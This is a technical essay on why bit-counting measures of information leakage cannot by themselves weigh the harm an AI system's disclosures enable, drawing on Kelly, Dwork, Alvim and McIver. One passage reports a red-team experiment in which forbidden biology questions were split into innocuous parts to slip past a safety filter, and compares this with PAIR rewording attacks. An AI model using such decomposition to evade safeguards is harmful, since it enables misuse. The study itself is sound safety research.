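Alvim and colleagues describe a more practical version, in which an attacker can ask whether the secret belongs to any chosen set, and effort is measured by the number of questions. With well-chosen questions, finding a secret that had probability p takes about log₂(1/p) questions, so a disclosure saves the attacker about as many questions as it contains bits. This fits an attacker who can find a secret by repeatedly halving the possibilities, but not one facing a vault that opens only when every dial is right, because each attempt tests only one combination.

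*A New Interpretation of Information Rate* (Kelly, 1956) describes a case in which the number of bits a gambler receives determines how fast their money can grow. The gambler has a private wire that carries the results of baseball games before the bookmakers hear them. The teams are evenly matched and the bets pay even money. If the wire is perfectly reliable, each result gives the gambler one bit of information, and they can double their money on every game by staking all of it.

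If the wire is sometimes wrong, staking everything is a poor strategy. Suppose it is right 90% of the time. Staking everything would multiply the gambler's expected wealth by 1.8 per game, or by 357 over ten games, but there is a 65% chance that a wrong tip bankrupts them along the way. Kelly asked instead which stake makes wealth grow fastest in the long run. If q is the chance that the wire is right and p the chance that it is wrong, the best fraction to stake is q − p, which is 80% here. A win then multiplies the gambler's wealth by 1.8 and a loss multiplies it by 0.2. The long-run growth rate, in doublings per game, is

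0.9 × log₂(1.8) + 0.1 × log₂(0.2) = 0.53

This is also the mutual information between the wire and the result, 0.53 bits per game. After nine wins and one loss, the gambler ends up with about 40 times the original stake.

Kelly proved the result not just for the baseball example but for any number of possible outcomes, and for odds that don't match the true probabilities. As long as the track keeps no share of the bets, inside information raises the maximum growth rate by exactly its mutual information. If the track takes a cut, the formulas become more complicated and the link with information is less direct.

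Kelly didn't assume that the gambler has any particular attitude to money. The logarithm in his result arises because each bet multiplies the gambler's wealth, so the logarithms of the multipliers add up over many bets and their average settles down. This requires a gambler who can reinvest winnings, choose how much to stake, and keep playing, so the result doesn't show that bits measure value in general.

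Kelly himself gave a case where the value of the wire is not proportional to the bits it conveys. The gambler's wife lets him bet one dollar a week but not reinvest his winnings, so he should put the whole dollar on whichever result has the best expected return. At even money, a wire that is right 60% of the time conveys 0.03 bits per game and earns him 20 cents a week on average. A wire that is right 90% of the time conveys 18 times as many bits but earns only four times as much.

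Some misuse of information does resemble Kelly's gambler. Kelly suggested that the wire might stand for all the inside information available to an investor. Someone who trades illegally on a steady flow of tips, betting part of their growing wealth each time, comes close to meeting Kelly's conditions, so the number of bits leaked per tip would be a reasonable guide to how fast the proceeds grow.

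Catastrophic harm is different because someone who releases a pathogen or shuts down a power grid may need to succeed only once, and the victims can't average that event against many others. The attacker's benefit also comes almost entirely from finishing, whereas the logarithmic gain function assigns the same gain to every doubling of a probability, even when success remains very unlikely. Both cases in which bits are the right value also ignore the size of the stakes. Kelly's growth rate is the same for a gambler who starts with $10 as for one who starts with $10 million, and the forecaster's penalty is the same whether the forecast concerns a trivial event or an epidemic. Scoring dangerous disclosures in unweighted bits therefore assumes that the recipient is in the position of that gambler or forecaster.

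Kelly also considered the general alternative, a cost function that measures how bad each possible error is. He set it aside as too broad to explain much about communication in particular. He noted that its average could not generally equal Shannon's rate, because the costs would usually "depend on things external to the system".

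## Why the weights need a model of the world

A short proof supports Kelly's remark that costs usually depend on things outside the system. Suppose 1,000 clinics keep their patient records in the same program, and one of the program's 1,024 files has a flaw that lets an attacker lock the records. An attacker considers every file equally likely to have the flaw and would never find it without help. An AI system then names the file, and the attacker tries to use the flaw against every clinic.

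In one possible world, none of the clinics has installed the fix. The attack works everywhere and costs each clinic $5,000, or $5 million in total. In another, all the clinics have installed the fix, and the attack fails everywhere. Everything else is the same, including the AI system's answer about the file and the attacker's beliefs about how many clinics have the fix.

| Quantity | No clinic has the fix | Every clinic has the fix |
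|---|---|---|
| Bits gained | 10 | 10 |
| Impermissible information leakage | 10 | 10 |
| Chance of naming the file in one try | rises from 1/1,024 to 1 | rises from 1/1,024 to 1 |
| Enabled harm | $5 million | $0 |

A formula that calculated enabled harm from the system, the secret and the recipient's beliefs would have to meet two requirements:

f(system, secret, beliefs) = $5 million, if no clinic has the fix

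f(system, secret, beliefs) = $0, if every clinic has the fix

The inputs are identical in both lines, and a function cannot give two outputs for the same inputs, so no such formula exists. This rules out every possible measure that uses only those inputs. It also rules out g-leakage if whoever fills in the table of gains doesn't know about the fix.

The error has no upper limit. Any single estimate is wrong by at least $2.5 million in one of the two worlds, and with a million clinics instead of a thousand, that minimum would be $2.5 billion.

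For the same reason, a score based only on the system, the secrets and the attacker's beliefs can't reliably rank disclosures by harm. Suppose a bank's software has a flaw too. In one world only the clinics have fixed their flaw, and in the other only the bank has. The score ranks the two disclosures the same way in both worlds, although the more harmful one in the first world is harmless in the second.

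The proof needs only one pair of worlds in which attackers haven't yet found out who has installed a fix. Real attackers can often find this out, so their beliefs would probably differ between the two worlds. Similarly, each time an organisation installed the fix for the PHP flaws in October 2026, a description of the flaws became a little less dangerous, but it still gave the same number of bits to anyone who had not yet seen it.

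### Three facts about one vault

Even if we knew exactly what the world is like, we still couldn't give each fact a fixed weight.

A vault holds $100,000, and stealing it counts as 100 units of harm. The front door needs a combination (fact A) and a key, whose hiding place is fact B. The back door needs only a code (fact C). The table shows how much harm each fact adds, depending on what the burglar already knows.

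| Burglar already knows | Learning A adds | Learning B adds | Learning C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| A | – | 100 | 100 |
| B | 100 | – | 100 |
| C | 0 | 0 | – |
| A and B | – | – | 0 |
| B and C | 0 | – | – |

Fact A adds 100 for a burglar who knows B, but nothing for one who knows C or who knows neither. A fixed weight would have to equal both 0 and 100. A burglar could learn the three facts in six different orders, and A adds 100 in only one of them. Its average is therefore about 17, which is the wrong weight for every burglar in the table.

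A and B are complements, meaning each is worth more to someone who has the other. For a burglar who already knows B, A and C are substitutes, because either would open the vault and learning one makes the other worthless.

Whether two facts are complements or substitutes also depends on what someone wants to do with them. *Informational Substitutes* (Chen and Waggoner, 2017) gives the example of temperature and dew point, the temperature at which moisture in the air starts to condense. Rain is likely when the two are close together, so someone deciding whether to take an umbrella needs both, and they are complements. For someone deciding how warmly to dress, either one gives a fair idea of the weather, so they are substitutes. Chen and Waggoner looked for facts that are substitutes in every possible decision, but apart from trivial cases their results were mostly negative. They note that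 economists can treat goods as having a value of their own, but the value of information has to come from its context.

An evaluator could replace the fixed weights with a complete table like the one for the vault. With 20 facts, the table would need about a million rows, one for each combination. To fill it in, the evaluator would also need to know that the vault has two doors and what opens each, which is a small world model.

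### The average Lithuanian woman

Recipients also know things that no evaluator would think to put in such a table. In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed that a database that publishes statistics should not let anyone learn anything about an individual that they could not have learned without it. Dwork proved in *Differential Privacy* that no useful database can meet this standard.

Suppose a woman's exact height is a sensitive secret, and a database gives the average heights of women of different nationalities. Someone has heard that Terry Gross is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. This reveals relatively little on its own, but with the database they can work out Gross's exact height, whether or not she is in it.

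In *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases*, Dwork and Naor (2010) generalise the example. They encrypt a secret, using as the key a result that users of the database could not have predicted. The encrypted secret is useless on its own, but anyone who has it can decrypt it once they learn the result. Nearly any useful database could complete a disclosure this way, because a database is useful only if people learn things from it that they couldn't have predicted.

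Encryption avoids the problem because the intended reader has a key, while an eavesdropper is supposed to learn nothing from the scrambled message. A public database has no key to separate honest users from snoops. Dwork therefore settled for differential privacy, a weaker guarantee that doesn't protect Gross's height, since the average would be almost the same without her. An AI system that answers questions from the public can't separate its users with a key either.

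An evaluator who gave the average height of Lithuanian women a weight of zero would be relying on an assumption about what people know, which they could not check by examining the database. That weight would be right for almost everyone. The theorem doesn't show that average heights are dangerous, and Dwork and Naor describe the recipient in their proof as "arguably contrived".

*Compositional security and collateral leakage* (Bordenabe, McIver and colleagues, 2016) shows that the same thing can happen with computer programs. Suppose a password is a single letter, A, B or C, and a website asks a user to replace it. A lax rule lets the user pick any letter at random, including the old one, while a strict rule requires a different letter. Under either rule, an onlooker then glimpses a letter that is not the new password, which leaves two candidates for the new password.

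The two rules leak the same amount about the new password. But suppose the user still uses the old password on another website. The onlooker learns nothing about the old password under the lax rule, but under the strict rule the letter they glimpsed is the old password half the time, so their chance of guessing it rises from 1/3 to 1/2. An inspector who looked only at what the two programs reveal about the new password would call them equally safe.

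### Labelling topics once and for all

A developer could try to do without a world model by labelling certain topics as dangerous in advance. The list of impermissible answers behind Glukhov and colleagues' score is one such set of labels.

The people who write the labels have a model of the world in mind, but the labels stay the same when the world changes. A label for flaws in medical software is useful until clinics install the fix, after which it serves little purpose. Harmless information can also become harmful. Alvim and colleagues point out that someone's favourite dish might reveal their risk of illness once researchers link that diet to a disease.

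Labels also have trouble with complements, as Glukhov and colleagues' own experiments show. The automatic filter that had flagged the forbidden questions as unsafe also protected the system under test. One simulated attacker split each forbidden question into harmless-looking parts and combined the answers. Another used PAIR, an existing method that keeps rewording a request until the system answers it.

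When the same language model played both attackers, splitting the biology questions into parts scored 0.95 on average, compared with 0.43 for PAIR. The splitting attacks typically took six exchanges and set off the filter an average of 0.34 times each, compared with 1.15 for PAIR. With a second model, the scores were lower but the pattern was the same. The filter recognised the forbidden questions but usually missed their parts.

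A broader label could cover everything about the vault. The developer would then need to know less about how the facts fit together, but the system would also have to refuse the locksmith.

### Learning the weights from experts

Another option is to ask experts how dangerous various disclosures are and train a statistical model to reproduce their ratings. Nobody would have to write down a world model, but the experts would still use their own. Suppose 70% of them assume that the clinics have not installed the fix and rate the name of the flawed file at 100, while the rest assume the opposite and rate it at 0. The average rating is 70, which is wrong whether or not the clinics have installed the fix. The trained model could do better if its inputs also included which clinics have the fix, but it would then contain its own world model.

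Experts can also be wrong about the world, as they were when they forecast how much AI would help the novices in Active Site's laboratory trial. Weights learned from those forecasts would have contained the same error.

Combinations make the ratings much harder to collect. Chen and Waggoner consider someone who can acquire only a limited number of facts and wants the most valuable set. If the facts are substitutes, an efficient method can find a set worth at least 63% as much as the best one. If they are complements, no method can guarantee finding a set worth anything unless it evaluates a number of sets that grows exponentially with the number of facts.

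For example, suppose that ten particular facts out of 50 are together enough to complete a task, and every other set of ten is useless. There are about 10 billion sets of ten. Experts who didn't understand the task might have to rate most of them before finding the dangerous one, whereas an expert who did could pick out the ten facts directly.

### Using the recipient's own valuation

Perhaps the recipient could supply the weights, since attackers have an incentive to work out what a fact is worth to them. Gain functions make this possible in principle, and Alvim and colleagues describe them as a way to model an attacker's situation. That situation includes the world outside the system.

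Suppose an attack costs $4,000 and earns the attacker $10,000 if they have the right file. The attack is worthwhile if they are at least 40% sure of the file. A tip that raises their confidence from 30% to 70% is then worth $3,000, because they can expect to spend $4,000 and earn $7,000. Now suppose half the clinics install the fix, and the attacker knows it. A successful attack earns only $5,000, so the attacker would need to be at least 80% sure. The same tip still raises their confidence to 70%, but it is now worth nothing because the attack isn't worthwhile at that level.

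*Making Information More Valuable* (Whitmeyer, 2022) gives general conditions under which a change to a person's decision problem makes information more valuable to them. These conditions depend on how the person's best expected payoff varies with their beliefs, so applying them requires knowing the payoffs as well as the beliefs.

Measuring how far the recipient's beliefs move isn't enough. Frankel and Kamenica (2019), in *Quantifying Information and Uncertainty*, prove that no metric between prior and posterior equals the value of news in any decision problem. They also prove that any measure that does equal that value is never negative for a single piece of news. Glukhov and colleagues' score can be negative for a single reply, so it can't be the value of that reply to any recipient, whatever they want to do with it.

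Knowing exactly how much an attacker values a piece of information is not enough to determine the harm it enables. In the original example, the attacker has the same beliefs in both worlds and would pay the same for the name of the file, although using it does $5 million of damage in one world and none in the other. The valuation depends on the attacker's model of the world, which may be wrong. It also leaves out losses that the attacker doesn't care about. For example, an attacker may earn $10,000 from an attack that costs the clinics $5 million.

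### Assuming the worst

A developer who doesn't know which world they are in could prepare for the worst one, but they would still need a model of the world to set an upper limit on the damage. Without a limit there is no worst world, because for any number of clinics, there is a possible world with ten times as many. Alvim and colleagues run into the same problem with additive leakage, which grows in proportion to the gains. If gains can be arbitrarily large, the worst case may not have a value.

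Ruling out very large losses is not enough to make the method useful, because the worst case also covers every possible recipient. By Dwork and Naor's argument, nearly any useful answer would complete a disclosure for some conceivable recipient. To prevent every such disclosure, a developer would have to withhold almost everything that makes the system worth using.

Alvim and colleagues solve the mathematical problem by considering only tables in which the gain from any one action varies by at most 1 between different values of the secret. To convert the result into dollars, someone has to decide how much money 1 stands for. If they decide that the loss can't exceed $5 million, they can calculate a worst case, and the next section examines what such limits guarantee. The $5 million is still a claim about the world, but it is much easier to defend than a forecast of who will attack whom.

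The method also loses the distinctions that weights are supposed to provide, unless the developer knows enough about each secret to set a separate cap for it.

### Information that keeps something alive

Some physicists have tried to define meaningful information without relying on anyone's judgment of its value. Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, object that the usual approach requires an outside scientist to give the system a goal. They propose that information is meaningful to a system if the system needs it to keep existing.

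We can test whether information helps something survive by comparing what happens with and without it. Imagine birds that remember where they have hidden food in a forest. If we moved the birds to random places, their memories would no longer match their surroundings, and more of them would die over the next year. The difference in survival measures the value of what they knew. If we swapped rocks between fields, about as many would crumble within a year as if we had left them in place, so a rock's correlation with its field has almost no value to the rock.

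The method can also separate useful bits from useless ones. Suppose an animal knows which of two equally likely places holds its food, and also has 1,000 bits of information about its surroundings that don't affect its survival. Kolchinsky and Wolpert scramble as much of the animal's information as they can without reducing its chance of survival, which removes 1,000 of the 1,001 bits and leaves the one about the food. They also note that there is no limit to how much a system can gain from a given amount of information, because that information might reveal a large source of energy or a danger to avoid.

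This may be the most careful attempt to get weights from the world instead of from someone's opinion, but it still needs a model of the world. To learn what scrambling does, researchers have to follow the system and its environment over time, either in reality or in a model. If there were food everywhere, scrambling the animal's one useful bit would do no harm, so that bit would be meaningless.

The researchers also have to decide where the system ends and its environment begins, how long to follow them, and what counts as continuing to exist. Kolchinsky and Wolpert measure existence by low entropy and acknowledge that the scientist chooses this measure. They argue that it is less arbitrary than choosing a goal, because a system usually has to survive to achieve anything else. This defence is reasonable for bacteria and birds but weaker for harm, since a clinic that loses its patients' records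 may survive despite serious damage.

An evaluator could adapt the method to measure enabled harm directly, by giving some attackers the name of the flawed file and others the name of a random file, and comparing the damage. Active Site's randomised trial did something similar with harmless tasks, and the organisers did not need a theory of why novices fail. But anyone who applies the result to skilled attackers or newer AI systems must make assumptions about how they compare with the novices and models in the trial.

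### How rough the model can be

The two-worlds proof rules out weights that don't depend on what the world is like, but not weights based on a rough model of it. An evaluator who doesn't know which clinics have the fix, but thinks there is a 30% chance that none do and a 70% chance that all do, can calculate an expected harm of $1.5 million. This is the correct expectation if the probabilities are right, though it isn't the actual damage in either world.

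A rough model can also be enough to rank disclosures. Suppose the evaluator knows only that between 10% and 40% of the clinics lack the fix. Naming the flawed file then enables between $500,000 and $2 million of harm. If revealing the password to a disused test server could do at most $10,000 of damage, the evaluator can be sure naming the file is worse without counting clinics. But if a second flaw could enable between $1 million and $3 million of harm, the two ranges overlap, and the evaluator would have to find out how many clinics have installed each fix to tell which flaw is worse.

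## What a limit on bits guarantees in every environment

Some guarantees about disclosures hold without a world model. They apply to every recipient, whatever that person believes or wants, and an inspector can check them by examining only the system. They are weaker than a forecast of enabled harm, and the strictest ones make a system much less useful.

These guarantees limit a recipient's best expected gain. To apply them to harm, we can set the gain function to the harm each action would cause. The best expected gain is then the most harm the recipient could expect to cause by trying, which we can call their potential harm. The bank employee who knew nine of the vault's ten settings had a potential harm of $977 from one attempt, and learning the tenth raised it to $1 million.

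### Answers that do not depend on the secret

Noninterference, which means that a system's output does not depend on a secret at all, gives the strongest guarantee. Seeing the output leaves everyone's beliefs about the secret unchanged. The plan that was best before is still best and has the same expected result, so the output adds nothing to potential harm through that secret, however much harm the secret could enable.

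The guarantee holds only if everything the recipient can observe is counted as output. *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage* (Issa, Wagner and Kamath, 2018) describes a leak in Secure Shell, a program for controlling a computer remotely. Secure Shell encrypts each keystroke but sends it immediately, so an eavesdropper can see the rhythm of the typing. Earlier researchers had used that rhythm to cut the number of passwords an attacker must try by a factor of at least 250, or about 8 bits. An inspector who looked only at the encrypted text would have missed those bits.

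The output must also stay independent of the secret when the recipient combines it with anything else they have. In an earlier example, two replies that each leaked nothing revealed a safe's combination when added together.

Even when these conditions hold, the guarantee covers only one secret. A reply that does not depend on the combination can still explain how to drill through the door. The system also can't use the secret to help anyone, including an owner who has forgotten the combination.

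### Redacting an answer

Most useful systems have to reveal something, so a developer may want to know at least whether one version of an answer is safer than another. If the developer makes a second version by deleting or blurring parts of the first, without consulting the secret again, nobody can gain more from the second version than from the first, because anyone who has the first could redact it themselves.

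McIver, Morgan and colleagues (2014), in *Abstract Channels and Their Robust Information-Leakage Ordering*, prove this for every prior and every gain function. In their example, one system reveals a person's country of birth, and another also reveals the state if that country is Australia. Anyone who hears "Queensland" can work out the country, so the first system never helps anyone more than the second.

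They also prove the converse, which researchers had called the Coriaceous Conjecture. If answer A never helps anyone more than answer B, under any prior and any gain function, then A is a redaction of B, meaning that some fixed procedure, possibly random, turns B into A. The statistician David Blackwell proved an equivalent result about experiments in the early 1950s.

The proof is geometric. Each redaction of B is a table of probabilities, so we can treat it as a point in a space with one dimension per entry. Together, the redactions form a shape without dents or holes, because choosing between two redactions at random gives another redaction. If A is not a redaction of B, it lies outside this shape, and a flat surface can separate the two. The direction perpendicular to that surface has one number for each pairing of a secret with an output of A, so it can serve as a gain function. With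 those gains and equally likely secrets, A is worth more than every redaction of B. A recipient of B turns its output into a choice of action, which amounts to redacting B, so a recipient with those gains would rather have A.

Most pairs of answers can't be ranked this way. For example, the combinations of two different safes can't be ranked, because each is worth more to somebody. Even two hints about the same secret often can't be ranked. Suppose exactly one of three safes is unlocked, and each is equally likely to be unlocked. The first informant picks one of the two locked safes at random and says that it is locked. The second gives an unreliable answer to whether the jeweller's safe is unlocked, saying yes 75% of the time if it is and a third of the time if it isn't.

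| | No informant | First informant | Second informant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | 0 bits | 0.58 bits | 0.12 bits |
| Chance of picking the unlocked safe | 33% | 50% | 47% |
| Chance of being right about the jeweller's safe | 67% | 67% | 69% |

The first informant conveys five times as many bits and is more useful to a burglar who will take anything. But someone who cares only about the jeweller's safe can already be right two-thirds of the time by assuming it is locked, and the first informant doesn't improve on that. The second informant improves on it a little. The probabilities come from a pair of channels in McIver and colleagues' paper. For any prior, the second channel is no better than the first for naming the secret in one guess, yet it is not a redaction of the first.

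Counting bits more thoroughly doesn't solve the problem. János Körner and Katalin Marton showed in the 1970s that one answer can convey at least as many bits as a second answer about every secret connected with its subject, even though the second is not a redaction of the first. By the converse theorem, somebody would then gain more from the second answer.

The gain function in the geometric proof may not describe any real person, but McIver and colleagues argue that it is prudent to assume as little as possible about an attacker. *Quantitative approaches to information protection* (2014), a set of lecture slides, adds that attackers think about what defenders consider unlikely and try to exploit it.

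A more practical difficulty is that the theorem concerns one recipient's gain, which may differ from the harm to others. Suppose the original answer includes a note that the owner has emptied the safe. A burglar who reads the note stays at home, while one who reads a redacted version without it may break in and injure a guard. The redacted version is worth less to the burglar but may cause more harm. The guarantee can fail even for gains if there are several recipients, because two burglars who both learn a combination may get in each other's way.

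### How far k bits can multiply a gain

A limit on bits does give a guarantee for a single answer, provided that we measure the bits by min-capacity. To calculate it, take each possible output and find the highest probability that any secret gives it. Then add up these probabilities and take the logarithm:

min-capacity = log₂ Σ (highest probability of the output under any secret)

If the system uses no randomness, each of these probabilities is 1, so the min-capacity is the logarithm of the number of possible outputs. A system with eight fixed replies has a min-capacity of 3 bits.

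Alvim and colleagues call the main result the Miracle Theorem. If a system's min-capacity is k bits, then for every prior and every gain function without negative entries,

best expected gain after the disclosure ≤ 2ᵏ × best expected gain before it

To see why, imagine a burglar without access to the system, which has eight possible replies. The burglar could pick one of the eight at random and act as if the system had sent it. One time in eight, they pick the reply the system would have sent and do as well as they would have with the system. The rest of the time, they gain at least zero. So the burglar can already expect at least an eighth of what they would gain with the system, and the system multiplies their expected gain by at most eight.

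The general proof starts from the definition of the best expected gain after a disclosure:

Σ over outputs of (max over actions of Σ over secrets of prior × P(output given secret) × gain)

Now replace each P(output given secret) with the highest probability that any secret gives that output. This can't lower the total if no gain is negative. The highest probability is the same for every secret, so we can move it outside the inner sum, leaving

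Σ over outputs of (highest probability) × (max over actions of Σ over secrets of prior × gain)

The first factor adds up to 2ᵏ, and the second is the best expected gain before the disclosure.

Suppose that, without help, a recipient could achieve at most a one-in-a-billion chance of killing a million people. Their potential harm is 0.001 deaths. An answer with a min-capacity of 20 bits can multiply this by at most 1,048,576, to about 1,049 deaths.

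| Min-capacity | Highest potential harm afterwards |
|---|---|
| 1 bit | 0.002 deaths |
| 10 bits | 1 death |
| 20 bits | 1,049 deaths |
| 30 bits | 1.07 million deaths |

At 30 bits the limit on deaths exceeds the million people at risk, so it no longer guarantees anything. Thirty bits is less than four characters of ordinary computer text. A system that can write any reply of 1,000 characters may have a min-capacity of 8,000 bits, which makes the multiplier 2 to the power of 8,000, a number with more than 2,400 digits. The guarantee is therefore useful when a system chooses from a short list of replies, but not for free conversation. The theorem gives only the multiplier, so the starting figure of 0.001 deaths has to come from a model of the world.

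Mutual information can't take the place of min-capacity here. Smith's all-or-nothing program, which printed a 64-bit secret one time in eight, leaked only 8.17 bits on average. If the theorem used that number, it would limit the rise in the attacker's chance of guessing the secret to 288-fold. The chance actually rises 2⁶¹-fold, because the program's min-capacity is 61 bits. Issa and colleagues prove that no constant multiple of mutual information is large enough for every system. For example, an informant who is right 50.1% of the time about which of two doors is unlocked has a min-capacity about 1,000 times their mutual information, and the ratio grows without limit as the informant's accuracy approaches 50%.

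Issa and colleagues derived min-capacity differently, by asking how much seeing the output could help an attacker guess any function of the secret, including a random one. The result is the same if the attacker gets several guesses, needs to be only approximately right, or chooses what to guess after seeing the output.

In a conversation, the limit has to cover the whole sequence of replies. Mestel (2019), in *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems*, shows that if the system uses no randomness, its min-capacity is the logarithm of the number of different sequences a user could see with the most revealing strategy. If such a system also has finitely many internal states, the leak grows either logarithmically or linearly with running time, and Mestel gives an efficient method for telling which.

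An alarm that can ring only once in a million seconds can produce about a million different records, or about 20 bits, while a light that can switch on or off every second can produce a million bits in the same time.

An inspector usually has to establish these numbers by reading the program. Issa and colleagues prove that the number of test runs needed to estimate the leak grows without limit as the rarest secret becomes less likely. The system might give a revealing reply only for that secret, and testing may never trigger it.

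### Why a fiftieth of a bit can matter

Ratios can make a trivial change look serious. Alvim and colleagues give the example of a probability that rises from 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ to 2⁻⁷⁰⁰. The ratio is 2³⁰⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, though the difference is less than 2⁻⁷⁰⁰, which is negligible. A rise from 50% to 60% multiplies the probability by only 1.2, but it adds 100,000 expected deaths if the event would kill a million people.

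Enabled harm is a difference, so a limit on differences would be more useful. As the previous section explained, no such limit exists if gains can be arbitrarily large. But there is one if harm is capped, for example if nobody could kill more than a million people.

The total variation distance between prior and posterior measures how far a reply moves the recipient's beliefs. It is the largest change in the probability of any event. If the recipient's probabilities for which of three safes is unlocked go from 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 to 3/4, 1/8 and 1/8, the distance is 1/4. A plan's expected harm can then change by at most a quarter of the cap, or 250,000 deaths.

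Alvim and colleagues prove that this limit is exact, meaning that for a given prior, the largest additive leakage under any capped gain function equals the cap multiplied by the average distance. In the cancer test described earlier, one person in 125 has the disease and the average distance is 0.0132. If having cancer rather than being healthy changes the payoff of each possible treatment by at most $1 million, the test can raise the average payoff by at most about $13,200. For a patient with a 50% chance of cancer before the test, the limit is $415,000.

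Pinsker's inequality connects the distance to bits. For a single reply, it gives

distance ≤ √(½ × ln 2 × relative entropy)

The relative entropy is the average of log₂(posterior/prior) over all possible secrets, weighted by the posterior. The factor ln 2, about 0.693, converts bits to the units of natural logarithms. Averaging the relative entropy over all replies gives the mutual information, and an average of square roots is never more than the square root of the average. So

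rise in potential harm ≤ cap × √(½ × ln 2 × mutual information)

For a fiftieth of a bit, the square root is √(0.5 × 0.693 × 0.02), or 0.083. With a cap of a million deaths, potential harm can therefore rise by up to about 83,000 deaths.

A disclosure can come very close to this limit. Suppose a saboteur can attack only one of two dams. One dam is weak, and its collapse would kill a million people. Each dam is equally likely to be the weak one, so without help the saboteur's potential harm is 500,000 deaths. An informant who is right 58.3% of the time about which dam is weak conveys a fiftieth of a bit and raises the potential harm to 583,000 deaths.

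Because of the square root, making the disclosure 100 times smaller reduces the limit only tenfold.

| Mutual information | Limit on the rise in potential harm |
|---|---|
| 1 bit | 589,000 deaths |
| 0.02 bits | 83,000 deaths |
| 0.0001 bits | 5,900 deaths |
| 0.000001 bits | 589 deaths |

To guarantee a rise of at most one death, a developer would have to keep the mutual information below three trillionths of a bit. Above 2.9 bits, the formula gives a bound higher than the cap, so it guarantees nothing.

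Min-capacity gives a different limit on the difference. Potential harm after the disclosure is at most the cap, and potential harm before it was at least 2⁻ᵏ times as much. Issa and colleagues use this argument to limit how far the chance of a correct guess can rise, and it works equally well for capped harm:

rise in potential harm ≤ cap × (1 − 2⁻ᵏ)

For a fiftieth of a bit, this is about 14,000 deaths instead of 83,000. But a fiftieth of a bit of min-capacity is a stricter requirement, which the informant in the dam example would fail with a min-capacity of 0.22 bits. If the developer can also show that potential harm was only 0.001 deaths to begin with, the Miracle Theorem limits the rise to 0.000014 deaths.

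### Recipients who would not have tried

The limits on potential harm assume that recipients were already doing as much harm as they could. Many people who could cause harm don't try because it isn't worth it to them, and a tiny disclosure can change their minds.

The criminal group described earlier would spend $2 million looking for a weakness in a cipher only if it thought there was at least a 40% chance that one existed. If a faint hint raises its estimate from 39% to 41%, the relative entropy is about a thousandth of a bit, but the group starts searching, and its chance of finding a weakness rises from zero to 20.5%.

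This case is consistent with the theorems. Without the hint, a search would have had a 19.5% chance of success, so the hint raised the group's potential for harm by only one percentage point. The Miracle Theorem doesn't apply to the group's own profits, because a failed search loses $2 million and the theorem excludes negative gains. Before the hint, the group's best option was not to search, which made nothing. Afterwards it could expect to make $50,000 by searching, and no multiplier can describe an increase from zero.

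The limit of 1,049 deaths still holds for people like this, since nobody's expected harm can exceed their potential harm. But the limit of 83,000 applies only to the rise in potential harm. If someone could have caused 400,000 expected deaths and chose not to, a hint that persuades them to go ahead can enable all 400,000 and more.

### Limiting every single reply

Differential privacy avoids this problem by using a different baseline. It compares two runs of the same system, one with a particular person's data and one without. The probability of any output can differ between the two runs by at most a factor of e^ε, which is about 1.105 when ε is 0.1.

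The probability of anything people later do because of the output also changes by at most this factor. If someone has a 1% chance of losing their job because of a published study, adding their data to the study can raise that chance to at most 1.105%. This holds even if the employer was close to a decision, because each possible result is nearly as likely with the person's data as without it. The designer doesn't need to know that jobs are at stake. The guarantee assumes that the person's data affects the outcome only through what the system publishes.

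A stricter version, local differential privacy, requires the same closeness between any two values of a secret. *An Extension of the Adversarial Threat Model in Quantitative Information Flow* (Zarrabian and Sadeghi, 2024) relates it to the Miracle Theorem. Min-capacity limits the best expected gain averaged over all replies, while local differential privacy limits how much any single reply can multiply the expected gain.

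Suppose a burglar asks whether a particular safe is unlocked, and one safe in a million is. A truthful yes-or-no answer has a min-capacity of 1 bit, so on average it can at most double the burglar's expected gain. But a yes makes the burglar a million times as confident that the safe is unlocked. If the system instead gives the wrong answer a quarter of the time, either answer is at most three times as likely when the safe is in one state as when it is in the other, so no reply can multiply any expected gain by more than three. Honest users also get the wrong answer a quarter of the time.

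Differential privacy suits personal data much better than dangerous knowledge. It protects what one person contributes but is designed to let a system learn what many people's data have in common. An AI system trained with this protection for each document would likewise be able to learn what many documents have in common. If a dangerous method appeared in 100 documents and ε were 0.1, the guarantee would allow those documents together to change the probability of an output by a factor of up to e¹⁰, or about 22,000.

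### Secrets connected with the disclosed one

A recipient may care about something the system has never handled, such as Terry Gross's height when the system publishes only the average height of Lithuanian women. Alvim and colleagues prove that the Miracle Theorem covers this case too. If the average must be one of 16 whole numbers of inches, the min-capacity is 4 bits. Publishing it can then multiply a recipient's best expected gain by at most 16, whether the recipient cares about Gross's height or something nobody has thought of. This is consistent with Dwork's argument that useful databases can always complete a disclosure for someone, because the theorem limits the size of such a disclosure without ruling it out.

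The proof again uses the channel's table. The outputs depend on a connected secret only through the original secret, so each probability in the connected secret's table is an average of the original table's probabilities for the same output. An average can't exceed the highest number that goes into it, so the highest probability for each output can't rise, and neither can the sum of those probabilities.

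In the one-letter password example from Bordenabe and colleagues, each of the three letters the onlooker might glimpse has a highest probability of 1/2. These probabilities sum to 1.5, so the glimpse can multiply the onlooker's chance of guessing anything by at most 1.5. Under the strict rule, the chance of guessing the old password rose by exactly this factor.

Mestel proves that for every channel, some connected secret comes as close to the limit as we like, so nobody can tighten the limit without knowing which secrets are connected. The limit holds only if the system has no other access to the connected secret. If the database also held Gross's height and sometimes revealed it, the inspector would have to include those replies in the calculation.

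### Recipients with limited computing power

These theorems assume recipients who can carry out any calculation instantly. McIver and colleagues show how the theorems can mislead when recipients have limited computing power. Suppose the secret is a prime number. One system prints its square, and another multiplies it by a larger random prime and prints the product. If the secret is 83, the first prints 6,889 and the second might print 8,051, which is 83 × 97. Either output determines the secret, so the two systems are equivalent under the theorems, and each counts as a redaction of the other.

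If the primes are hundreds of digits long, any computer can find the square root, but nobody is known to be able to factor the product in a useful time. A developer who "redacted" the product into the square would therefore reveal the secret. McIver and colleagues expect a weaker guarantee to hold, namely that redaction is safe if the recipient could have done it with a feasible amount of computing.

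The limits also don't restrict answers that carry zero bits, such as the prime factors of a public number. Such an answer has a min-capacity of zero because only one correct reply is possible, but it may be exactly what an attacker needs.

An inspector can close this gap by counting every reply the system's format allows, including replies an ideal mathematician could rule out. The argument about the burglar and the eight replies then works for people with ordinary computers, because picking a reply at random takes no skill. An attacker who learns which of a million lines of code contains a flaw could instead have picked a line at random and tried the same attack. The answer multiplies their chance of success by at most a million, even if they could never have found the flaw by reading the code.

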